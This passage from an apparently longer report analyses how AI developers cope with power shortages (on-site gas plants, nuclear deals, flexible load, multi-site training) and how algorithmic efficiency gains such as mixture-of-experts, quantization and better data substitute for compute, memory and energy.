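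A developer can also buy another company's place in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues describe a delivery slot that sold for 16% above the turbine's fixed price, or 46% above it with all costs included. If a similar premium applied to the whole plant in the one-gigawatt example, the developer would break even if the purchase saved about five weeks in the high case or ten months in the low case. In September 2026 Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators for $3.4 billion, including installation. OnePWR, a Texas supplier, had placed the orders two years earlier but then lacked the money to complete them. Anthropic should have the generators within two years, according to National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*. The price of $2,000 per kilowatt is no higher than the top of Rabobank's usual range for engines.

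Jefferies expects transformers, switchgear and skilled labor to become the next limits. Large turbine plants with a steam stage need boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200 of them. Engine plants don't need boilermakers, but building them takes electricians away from the data center next door.

### Permits and pipelines

In most areas, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year must go through a full federal air review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even with good pollution controls, a plant reaches that threshold at about 259 MW. A gigawatt plant could therefore emit about four times that amount, unless the developer limits its running hours or uses cleaner equipment.

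Oracle's Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, shows how hard it is to get around the 250-ton emissions limit. The developer first applied for two separate gas plants, each with emissions just under the limit. One could have emitted 521 tons, but the developer promised to restrict its operation to keep emissions to 248.9 tons. State officials thought they couldn't enforce such a tight restriction, and the public sent 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92%. In August the state's supreme court halted the new permit proceeding, and on September 1 the court refused to let it resume.

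Fuel cells also need gas. In July the state's top land official rejected a pipeline meant to supply the site, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. The pipeline company missed its August deadline and now aims for February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full power in mid-2028. The developer chose this plant for speed, but on that schedule it will reach full power more than two years after the redesign.

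xAI avoided much of this delay by starting before it had permits. Mississippi treated its turbines as temporary and let them run for up to a year without an air permit, then approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines in March 2026. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April. Its complaint counts at least 27 turbines that could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, roughly 3.5 times as much as a plant of that size with the pollution controls in Holbrook and colleagues' calculation.

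xAI argued that turbines on trailers are mobile and so exempt. On October 30 a federal judge rejected that argument and let the case proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The US Justice Department had also asked her to dismiss it because the military uses xAI's models, but she found national security irrelevant to the case, as Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports. She has not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction. If xAI loses, the cost of its early start could include penalties or a shutdown, but it has already had more than a year of use from the turbines.

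### Breakdowns

A power plant needs experienced operators, and many data center developers have none. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* describes power companies getting more calls from developers that have broken their turbines and can't repair them. The Abilene site reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. In July 2026, a small off-grid data center in Virginia had to run on diesel generators when its turbines failed for 24 hours.

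The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that on-site power is "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicted that many of the planned plants will never be built. Developers publish few reliability figures, so the incidents don't show how often on-site plants fail. By Thomas's revenue estimates, a gigawatt site loses about $30 million for each day without power, which is much less than it gains by opening a year earlier. Repeated outages could still scare off lenders or customers who need a dependable service.

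### Neighbors, gas bills and the climate

People living a few hundred feet from Vantage's turbines compare the noise to jet engines. During the July failure in Virginia, residents complained of burning lungs when wildfire smoke had already worsened the air. Neighbors often have little say before a plant is built. An Ohio law passed in 2025 allows on-site plants to be approved within 45 days, without public notice or a hearing.

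The gas these plants burn also affects the gas bills of people far away. The Powerline's *Data Centers Must Promise Not to Raise Americans’ Gas Bills* cites an estimate that data centers will add $5.3 billion to $14.4 billion to other customers' gas bills in 2030. Mitsubishi, which makes turbines for a Google site in Wyoming, replies that dedicated power plants spare the grid and keep local electricity customers from paying for it. That doesn't address gas bills, since a data center with its own plant still competes for gas. But a data center on the grid would raise demand for gas too, so only part of the increase comes from building on site.

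Fortune (2026) reports that 99 proposed plants could add 20% to the emissions of the American power industry, counting everything the plants would emit. BloombergNEF estimates a similar total for all announced plants, 345 million tons a year, but puts the increase at 10% because it subtracts the emissions the data centers would have caused by using the grid. Both figures assume that developers build every plant. If they install only the 22 to 32 GW that S&P forecast, BloombergNEF's total implies at most about 45 to 65 million tons a year.

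Developers mostly reply that gas is temporary. OpenAI says it may be necessary in the near term, according to Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026), and Musk says it will be needed for several years to supplement solar power. Project Jupiter's developers have promised 500 MW of renewable power by 2028 and another 500 MW by 2032. However, Thomas found that developers almost always build a gas plant first.

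BloombergNEF warns that many of these plants will keep running after the grid connection arrives, and the costs in the one-gigawatt example suggest it is right. Once a developer has paid for its engines, each megawatt-hour costs $32 to $40 in gas plus maintenance, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. Jefferies adds that a site without a grid connection avoids transmission charges of $100 to $350 per megawatt-day, or about $37 million to $128 million a year for a gigawatt. Unless regulators limit the plant's running hours, its owner may have little reason to turn it off.

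## Long-term power contracts, relocation and flexible demand

A developer that doesn't want to run power plants can sign a power purchase agreement, in which it promises to pay a plant's owner a fixed price for electricity, often for 15 or 20 years. The owner usually still sells the electricity into the regional market, and the two companies settle the difference between the market price and the fixed price. For example, if the fixed price is $80 per megawatt-hour, the developer pays the owner $30 when the market price is $50, and the owner pays the developer $20 when the market price is $100. The owner receives $80 either way and can borrow against that income to build or repair the plant.

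A developer that signs a long-term power contract still has to wait for a grid connection if its data center doesn't have one. Meta has agreed to buy the whole output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois, but the electricity will go to the regional grid, not directly to Meta's data centers, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Constellation Energy rallies 15% on Meta nuclear power deal*.

Building next to an existing plant can shorten the wait for power. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the grid operator PJM to offer new kinds of service to such sites. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW data center that gets 900 MW from the plant beside it and buys only 100 MW of guaranteed service from the grid. PJM has to plan lines and capacity for only that 100 MW. Another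 new service lets a site start before the grid upgrades are finished if it accepts interruptions. But if the plant was already running, its other customers have to get the 900 MW elsewhere.

### New supply or someone else's

A power contract adds supply when it pays for a restart, an upgrade or a new reactor that would not have gone ahead without it. A contract that keeps open a plant that would otherwise have closed preserves existing supply. If the plant would have kept running anyway, the contract only changes who has a claim on its electricity.

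| Plant | Buyer | Capacity in the deal | New or restored capacity | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | Two rural cooperatives | 800 MW | 800 MW | By March 2027 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | Microsoft | 835 MW | 835 MW | 2027 |
| Clinton, Illinois | Meta | 1,121 MW | 30 MW | June 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Google | 615 MW | 615 MW | 2029 |
| Upgrades at 11 reactors | Google | 890 MW | 890 MW | 2028 to 2032 |
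| Constellation's existing plants | Google | 2,700 MW | None | Already running |

The technology companies' deals in the table cover about 6.2 GW, of which 2.4 GW is new or restored capacity. None of that capacity will come online before 2027, while on-site gas plants already supply more than 2.4 GW.

The Clinton deal is the hardest to classify. The plant's owner, Constellation, points out that Clinton nearly closed in 2017 after years of losses, and that Meta's contract replaces a state subsidy ending in mid-2027. If the plant would otherwise have closed, the deal preserves over a gigawatt of generating capacity. But the danger of closure was clearer in 2017 than it is now, when data centers are competing for electricity.

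Google's October 2026 agreement with Constellation covers both new and existing capacity. Reuters' *Google signs massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy in US* reports that 890 MW will come from upgrades to existing reactors and 2,700 MW from plants that are already running. Buying power from the running plants does not by itself reduce the supply available to others, but if Google builds 2,700 MW of data centers to use it, the region will have that much less for everyone else.

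### The restarts in late 2026

Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* counts 2.25 GW from the three restarts, but Palisades, the first of them, doesn't supply an AI company. Two rural power cooperatives will take all of its output, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026).

Restarts can also be delayed, as at Palisades. Its owner, Holtec, originally planned to generate power in the fall of 2025. According to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026), inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, and in 2026 a fuel assembly tipped by 30 degrees during loading. Holtec has a contract to sell power by March 1, 2027. WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026) reported that the US energy secretary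 said in late October that the reactor could restart by the end of November.

Constellation said the restart of Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, was ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its environmental review in September 2026, but the project still needs approvals from the commission.

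The wait for a grid connection nearly delayed the Crane reactor's restart by years. The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival* reports that earlier projections had put its return in 2031. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) describes how FERC then let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia. Without the transfer, Crane would have had to wait in the same kind of queue as a new reactor, even if it was ready to run.

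Restarts are fairly cheap. Crane's $1.6 billion budget comes to about $1,900 per kilowatt, within the usual range for piston engines, and the plant burns no gas. But few closed American reactors are intact enough to restart. The upgrades for Google will cost Constellation over $4.3 billion, or at least $4,800 per kilowatt, and Investing News Network's *US Nuclear Plants Get Boost from Google, Oracle* (2026) gives 2032 as the date for the full 890 MW. The same article mentions an Amazon contract that adds 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland.

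Other upgrades are further away. The Energy Department has offered the power company Vistra a conditional loan of up to $4.2 billion to add 433 MW at three plants. The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B* reports that regulators expect Vistra to file its applications between 2029 and 2032, while the government wants 5 GW of upgrades nationwide by 2029 or 2030.

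New reactors will take even longer. Google's 2024 agreement with the reactor developer Kairos Power covers up to 500 MW by 2035, with the first unit planned for 2030. Amazon has invested more than $500 million in small reactors. Neither investment will help a developer that needs power in 2027 or 2028, so these deals are mainly a bet that demand will still be growing in the 2030s.

### Moving to the power

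A developer can also build data centers where the grid has spare capacity. Training doesn't need to be near customers, and distance adds little to a chatbot's response time. Light in optical fiber travels 2,000 kilometers in about a hundredth of a second, while a chatbot takes seconds to answer.

Paying more for electricity to start earlier is usually worthwhile. At Rabobank's grid price of $90 to $95 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt costs about $0.8 billion a year. Power at twice that price elsewhere would add another $0.8 billion a year. The estimates in the one-gigawatt example value opening a year earlier at $3 billion to $12 billion, enough to cover the higher price for at least three and a half years.

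Moving abroad rarely saves time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025 and that American projects move faster than foreign ones. Some regions also carry other risks. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt the Gulf states' investment in AI.

Spare capacity attracts other developers too. Texas drew many data centers, including the first Stargate site, but its grid operator, ERCOT, now forecasts a power shortage in summer 2028, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*.

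Some companies propose moving data centers to orbit, where solar panels can get nearly constant sunlight. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with AI chips by early 2027, and SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. Heat is a serious obstacle because a satellite can lose it only by radiation. A perfect radiator at 27°C sheds about 0.92 kilowatts per square meter, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data center would need at least 1.1 square kilometers of radiators. Launch costs would also have to fall a lot, and no orbital site is close to the size of an ordinary data center.

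### Cutting load for a few hours

Utilities build enough power plants and lines to meet demand in the hottest and coldest hours of the year, so much of that equipment is idle the rest of the time. A data center could use this spare capacity without raising peak demand if it cut its load during peak hours.

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing American power system could supply 76 GW of new load if new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity use, 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* that 76 GW is close to what data centers might need in 2030.

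Cutting a data center's annual power use by a quarter of a percent is equivalent to shutting it down completely for 22 hours. The Duke researchers expected smaller cuts spread over about 85 hours, during which a data center would keep about three quarters of its load on average. If a one-gigawatt data center earns $12 billion a year, the lost computing would be worth about $30 million, far less than the value of connecting a year earlier.

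The 76 GW is an upper estimate of what developers could use soon, because the researchers compared generating capacity with demand in 22 large regions without modeling the power lines within each one. A data center on a power line already at capacity couldn't use spare generation elsewhere. Everyone also has to trust that the cuts will happen, because a data center that stays on during a heat wave could cause blackouts.

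Small trials show that AI data centers are technically able to cut their power use when the grid is strained. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours during peak demand. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could tolerate delay and left urgent ones alone. Google cut the power used by its machine learning work during three grid events in Omaha in 2024. The Phoenix cluster probably drew less than a megawatt, and neither trial shows how a gigawatt campus would behave in the middle of a large training run.

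Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* predicts that users will notice slower and less reliable AI services on peak days, but argues that cheaper electricity is worth this minor inconvenience. A developer can avoid these disruptions by switching to batteries or backup generators, though diesel generators would worsen air pollution on days when it may already be bad.

Regulation has been a larger obstacle than software. PJM proposed an interim service for large customers that would let it cut off those without matching new supply. Google and Constellation presented their deal on October 6 as an answer to that proposal. Three days later FERC rejected most of PJM's proposal because it intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together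 in a one-year review. Other grid operators filed plans for flexible load (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Until such rules take effect, a developer that offers to cut its load might not be connected any sooner.

### One training run at several sites

If no single site can supply enough power, a developer can split a training run across several. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, the sites exchange and average their gradients (the adjustments each has calculated for the model's parameters), which keeps the copies identical.

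For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, every exchange is 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits. To complete the exchange within a ten-second step, each of two sites has to send 1.6 trillion bits per second. Private fiber can carry this, but ordinary internet connections can't. Distance matters much less, since a signal travels 2,000 kilometers in about a hundredth of a second.

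The sites can also exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, training the trillion-parameter model requires an average of only 3.2 billion bits per second. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the developer has to check that this doesn't make the final model worse.

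The startup Prime Intellect tested this approach over the public internet in 2024. Up to 14 groups of GPUs on three continents trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, exchanging results every 100 steps. The chips spent 83% to 96% of the time computing. By the 6 × N × D rule, the run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of Chinchilla's training compute.

Far larger training runs have used private networks. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023, exchanging updates between them at every step, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had done the same with GPT-4.5. Neither company published enough information to calculate how much this slowed training.

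Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites. Most of the time goes into generating attempts, which any site can do with a recent copy of the model. The sites send back only the attempts and their scores, which are much smaller than gradients.

Ostrovsky expects leading training runs to need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. The largest American power plant can produce about 7 GW. Epoch AI worked out a plan for a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. That seems likely, because each extra site needs its own land, permits and grid connection, and most developers can still find a single site that is large enough.

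### Tariffs, pauses and household bills

Someone has to pay for new power lines and plants even if the data center never opens. Many utilities therefore have special tariffs for large customers, such as AEP Ohio's, which requires minimum payments. These tariffs move the risk from households to developers and discourage speculative requests for power. The Information reports that regulated utilities plan to spend $1.1 trillion to meet demand growth driven mainly by AI, and to charge their customers for it.

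Developers have also volunteered to pay. Many of the largest cloud companies have signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. In Wisconsin, Oracle has agreed to absorb about $300 million in energy costs at the Point Beach nuclear plant if the state approves.

By late 2025, local opposition had delayed or blocked at least 16 data center projects worth $64 billion, according to Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI-energy nexus*. Officials in Georgia, Illinois and several other states were turning to temporary bans on construction. Texas paused data center approvals in August 2026 but still allowed power projects, and VoltaGrid got its permit for Stargate Frontier in November.

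The evidence on household bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, which found that states with growing electricity use tended to have lower average prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centers, often had smaller price increases than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also finds no evidence so far that data centers are a major cause of higher household rates, though it wants data centers to cover their own costs.

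In the first quarter of 2026, however, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and PJM's independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers. Some analysts blame PJM's demand forecasts instead, because prices rose much less in Texas, where the market relies less on forecasts.

Both findings can be right. A new customer helps pay for existing lines and plants while a grid has spare capacity, but once that capacity is gone, everyone pays more for the remaining supply. For a household that accounts for 2 kilowatts of PJM's peak demand, the rise in PJM's capacity price from $29 to $333 per megawatt-day would increase the monthly capacity cost from about $2 to $20 if the utility passed all of it on. Data centers caused only part of that rise.

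### Does power limit AI development?

*Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls rapid access to electricity "by far the most pressing need today". CSIS (2025) forecast that power demand from American AI data centers would grow from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW by 2030. Anthropic has estimated that the American AI industry will need at least 50 GW by 2028. Both organizations compare expected demand with how fast utilities and regulators normally add supply.

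Epoch AI's Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because developers can afford it. Ostrovsky likewise argues that energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Thomas estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year. At grid prices, electricity costs only about 7% to 8% of that.

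*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, treats usable computing as the smaller of the power available and the power that the installed chips could use. It concludes that the United States is short of power and China is short of chips. Extra chips would have little value if power were short across the whole American industry, yet developers have bid up memory prices and signed supply agreements for years ahead. They may be buying for sites that will get power later, but they evidently don't expect their chips to sit unused for long.

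Power shortages clearly do constrain individual sites. Developers pay more for on-site electricity than for grid power and buy turbine delivery slots at a premium, which they would be unlikely to do if they could connect to the grid on time. These payments support CSIS's account of the delays and Epoch AI's account of the remedy. The largest data centers have also kept growing as fast as before.

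Forecasts of a general shortage have been less reliable. PJM's auction in July 2026 fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, and PJM planned a special purchase of up to that much new capacity. FERC suspended the purchase until February 2027, partly over who should pay (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*). By November, utilities had cut their forecasts of large new customers, and analysts at Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The planned purchase could therefore shrink by over 90% without any new power plants.

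Some developers may have left the queue because they couldn't get a connection in time, so the lower forecasts don't prove that power is plentiful. On balance, the evidence from 2026 favors Epoch AI's view for the largest developers, which can pay for another source of power or move to another region. A smaller company that can't afford its own plant or a 20-year contract may have to wait.

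## Better algorithms in place of compute, memory and energy

A developer that can't get more chips or power can try to do more with what it has. A more efficient method usually saves one input and may use more of another, so its value depends on what the developer is short of. In 2026, developers were often short of memory chips.

### Running only part of the model

An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and a small network selects a few experts for each token. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, that takes 26 billion FLOP per token, compared with 800 billion if the model used every parameter.

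The energy saving is proportional to the compute saving. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If GPUs take 40% of a data center's power, each one accounts for about 1,750 watts of the total, and when it runs at 30% of its top speed, each FLOP takes about 6 trillionths of a joule. A token then takes about 0.15 joules in a model with 13 billion active parameters and 4.7 joules in one with 400 billion. Writing text takes several times more energy per token, because chips run much further below their top speed when they generate tokens one by one.

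The thirtyfold saving overstates the gain, since a dense model with 400 billion parameters would be more capable. The MIT-led study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that mixture-of-experts models need about half as much training compute as dense models for the same performance. Steven Byrnes's 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the best versions may need a third as much.

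The method saves compute and energy but needs more memory, because the chips still have to hold every parameter. At two bytes each, 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten H100s, while a dense model with 13 billion would fit on one. A large provider can spread that memory over thousands of users, but a small one can't.

### Fewer bits per number

Developers can store each parameter less precisely. Using 8 bits instead of 16 shrinks the 400-billion-parameter model from 800 to 400 gigabytes, so it needs five H100s. At 4 bits, it needs three. An H100 also does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones within the same power limit, which roughly halves the energy per operation.

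Rounding a model's numbers to fewer bits adds errors, so developers often keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. The savings are also limited because, as Byrnes points out, a number can't have less than one bit. A developer already at 4 bits can gain at most another factor of four.

### Attention that stores or reads less

Almost all language models are Transformers, networks built around attention, the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values, in each layer. The memory this takes per token is

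2 × layers × attention heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token, a model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each in every head. At two bytes per number, that takes about 2.6 million bytes per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 336 gigabytes, which is more than the parameters of many models take up.

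In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. With eight heads per group, the conversation needs only 42 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits would leave 570 gigabytes for conversations on a server with eight H100s. With this sharing, the server can hold 13 conversations of that length instead of one, or 27 if it also stores the keys and values at 8 bits. An earlier version, in which all heads shared one set, saved more memory but made models worse. Later designs, including one from DeepSeek that compresses the keys and values, recovered most of the lost quality.

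Other methods reduce how much data the model reads from memory, rather than how much it stores. A model might read only 2,000 of the 128,000 earlier tokens, about 1.6%, but it first needs a way to choose them that takes little compute. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but accesses memory less often, and Byrnes cites a threefold speedup for some training setups.

These savings matter more when memory is expensive. DRAM costs about 4.5 times as much as a year earlier, but a developer that cuts its memory use per conversation to an eighth still pays 44% less for that memory than before the price rise. Grouped-query attention was already common before 2026, however, so most developers need newer methods to offset the increase. Mixture-of-experts models use more memory to save compute, so they are less attractive when memory is scarce than when compute or power is.

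### Better optimizers and better text

The optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, while a newer one called Muon keeps only one for most parameters. At four bytes per average, dropping one average for each of 400 billion parameters saves 1.6 trillion bytes, the memory of 20 H100s. A better optimizer can also reach the same loss with less compute, though Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of less than twofold from optimizer choice.

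Choosing better text can save much more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) trained small models on public datasets from different years. With a 2025 dataset, they needed a twelfth as much compute to match the best result that 10¹⁹ FLOP could achieve with a 2019 one. On a single H100 at 30% of its top speed, that cuts training from about nine hours to 46 minutes.

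Strict filtering makes a shortage of text worse, because a developer that discards 90% of its pages has to find ten times as many or repeat the ones it keeps more often. Patel and Han think strict filtering could even harm leading models, which train on so many tokens that developers would have to repeat a small dataset dozens of times.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers combine these savings into a single measure, algorithmic efficiency, and estimate how fast it grows.

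*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is the usual reference for how fast algorithms improve each year. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is usually rounded to a threefold gain per year. A later recalculation with updated data gives a much wider range, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

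The study's data come from models that companies trained, not from experiments. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their unpublished methods are. Without data on those methods, a statistical model will attribute some of their effect to compute, or some of compute's effect to them. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

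Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of text prediction. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale, then assumed that a model's capability is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell to about a sixth of its level each year.

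The result depends heavily on k. One Llama family gives a fourfold yearly gain and another gives a twentyfold gain, while the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. If k is too low, the formula attributes too little of the improvement in models to compute and too much to methods.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, measured how quickly followers can match an earlier leader. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he picked several capability levels and tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each one. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two models.

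| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability of leading models | about 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho's own guess in 2026 | All training, including later stages | about 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around his own forecast of 20× |

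Catching up is faster partly because followers can distill the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Later models may also have trained on material that resembles the tests. A commenter on Scher's post thought his method unreliable, but made a forecast for the next year that implied a nearly 13-fold gain. They therefore disagreed less about the size of the effect than about how precisely it can be measured.

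Companies' own figures may count some gains twice. Byrnes describes a developer whose chips run at 60% of their top speed. When it buys more chips, communication problems reduce that figure to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The developer might report a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but the larger number of chips already accounts for all the extra computing.

### Gains that grow with scale

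Algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 if the trend in *Algorithmic progress in language models* is right. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the gain.

Researchers began with a small Transformer and changed one part at a time, such as the optimizer, the way the model marks each token's position, or the way it keeps numbers from growing too large. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Methods that fix the same weakness can't each deliver their full benefit.

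Estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better ways of dividing text into tokens bring the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold.

To explain it, they trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. At an easily reached loss, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at a lower loss it was 29 times as efficient. They extrapolated the curves to the compute of notable models in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

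| Source of the gain | Gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× |
| Rebalancing model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both help more at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues removed most of the improvements made to Transformers since 2017, the slope of the curve barely changed, so those improvements help small and large models about equally.

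Their figures imply that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.2. A developer that used the same Transformer from 2018 onward and only bought more chips would therefore seem to have better algorithms every year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with its own earlier models.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves several orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. Their single-layer LSTMs might have scaled more steeply with better settings. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference in slope by 25%, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho notes that models kept improving in the year before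 his essay without much growth in training compute, and gains from scale can't easily explain that improvement.

### What a developer short of compute can expect

If a method's gain grows with scale, the developers with the most chips benefit most. For example, a developer with a hundredth of another's compute would gain about a fifth as much by switching from LSTMs to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods are also harder to discover with small experiments.

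Methods that everyone adopts don't close the gap either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples for everyone in a year, the leader's effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 15-fold, while that of a developer with a fixed number of chips grows only threefold.

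A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can still reach the leader's current level in about two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, 15 months if they improve sixfold, and 10 months at Scher's median of 16-fold. The leader will have moved on by then, but a product as good as last year's best may be enough for many customers.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a similar difference. Training compute for the best models in its data rose nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to about a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Better methods mattered much more among the smallest models that reach a given score. A developer short of compute should therefore gain more from better algorithms by building small, capable models than by trying to build the best ones.

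All of these forecasts multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that doubling either one always has the same effect. Most models of AI progress include this assumption untested. Developers in any one year tend to use similar methods and similar amounts of compute, so there are almost no examples of old methods used with huge amounts of compute or new methods used with very little. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they lacked the data to check whether gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are among the few direct tests, and their results for the largest gain contradict the assumption.

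### Better methods or better data

A developer that is short of text wants algorithms that learn more from each token. The loss formula can represent this with two efficiency factors:

L = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β

Doubling q_N makes the model behave as if it had twice as many parameters, and doubling q_D makes it behave as if it had twice as much text. With the refitted constants, either change lowers Chinchilla's loss by about 0.017. For the model with 7 trillion parameters and the same text, doubling q_D still lowers the loss by 0.017, but doubling q_N lowers it by only 0.003.

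*Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes most of the gain to more efficient use of data (q_D), which would ease a shortage of text. The evidence for this is thin. Ho has since written that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. The study also can't separate the effect of methods that learn more per token from the effect of better training data.

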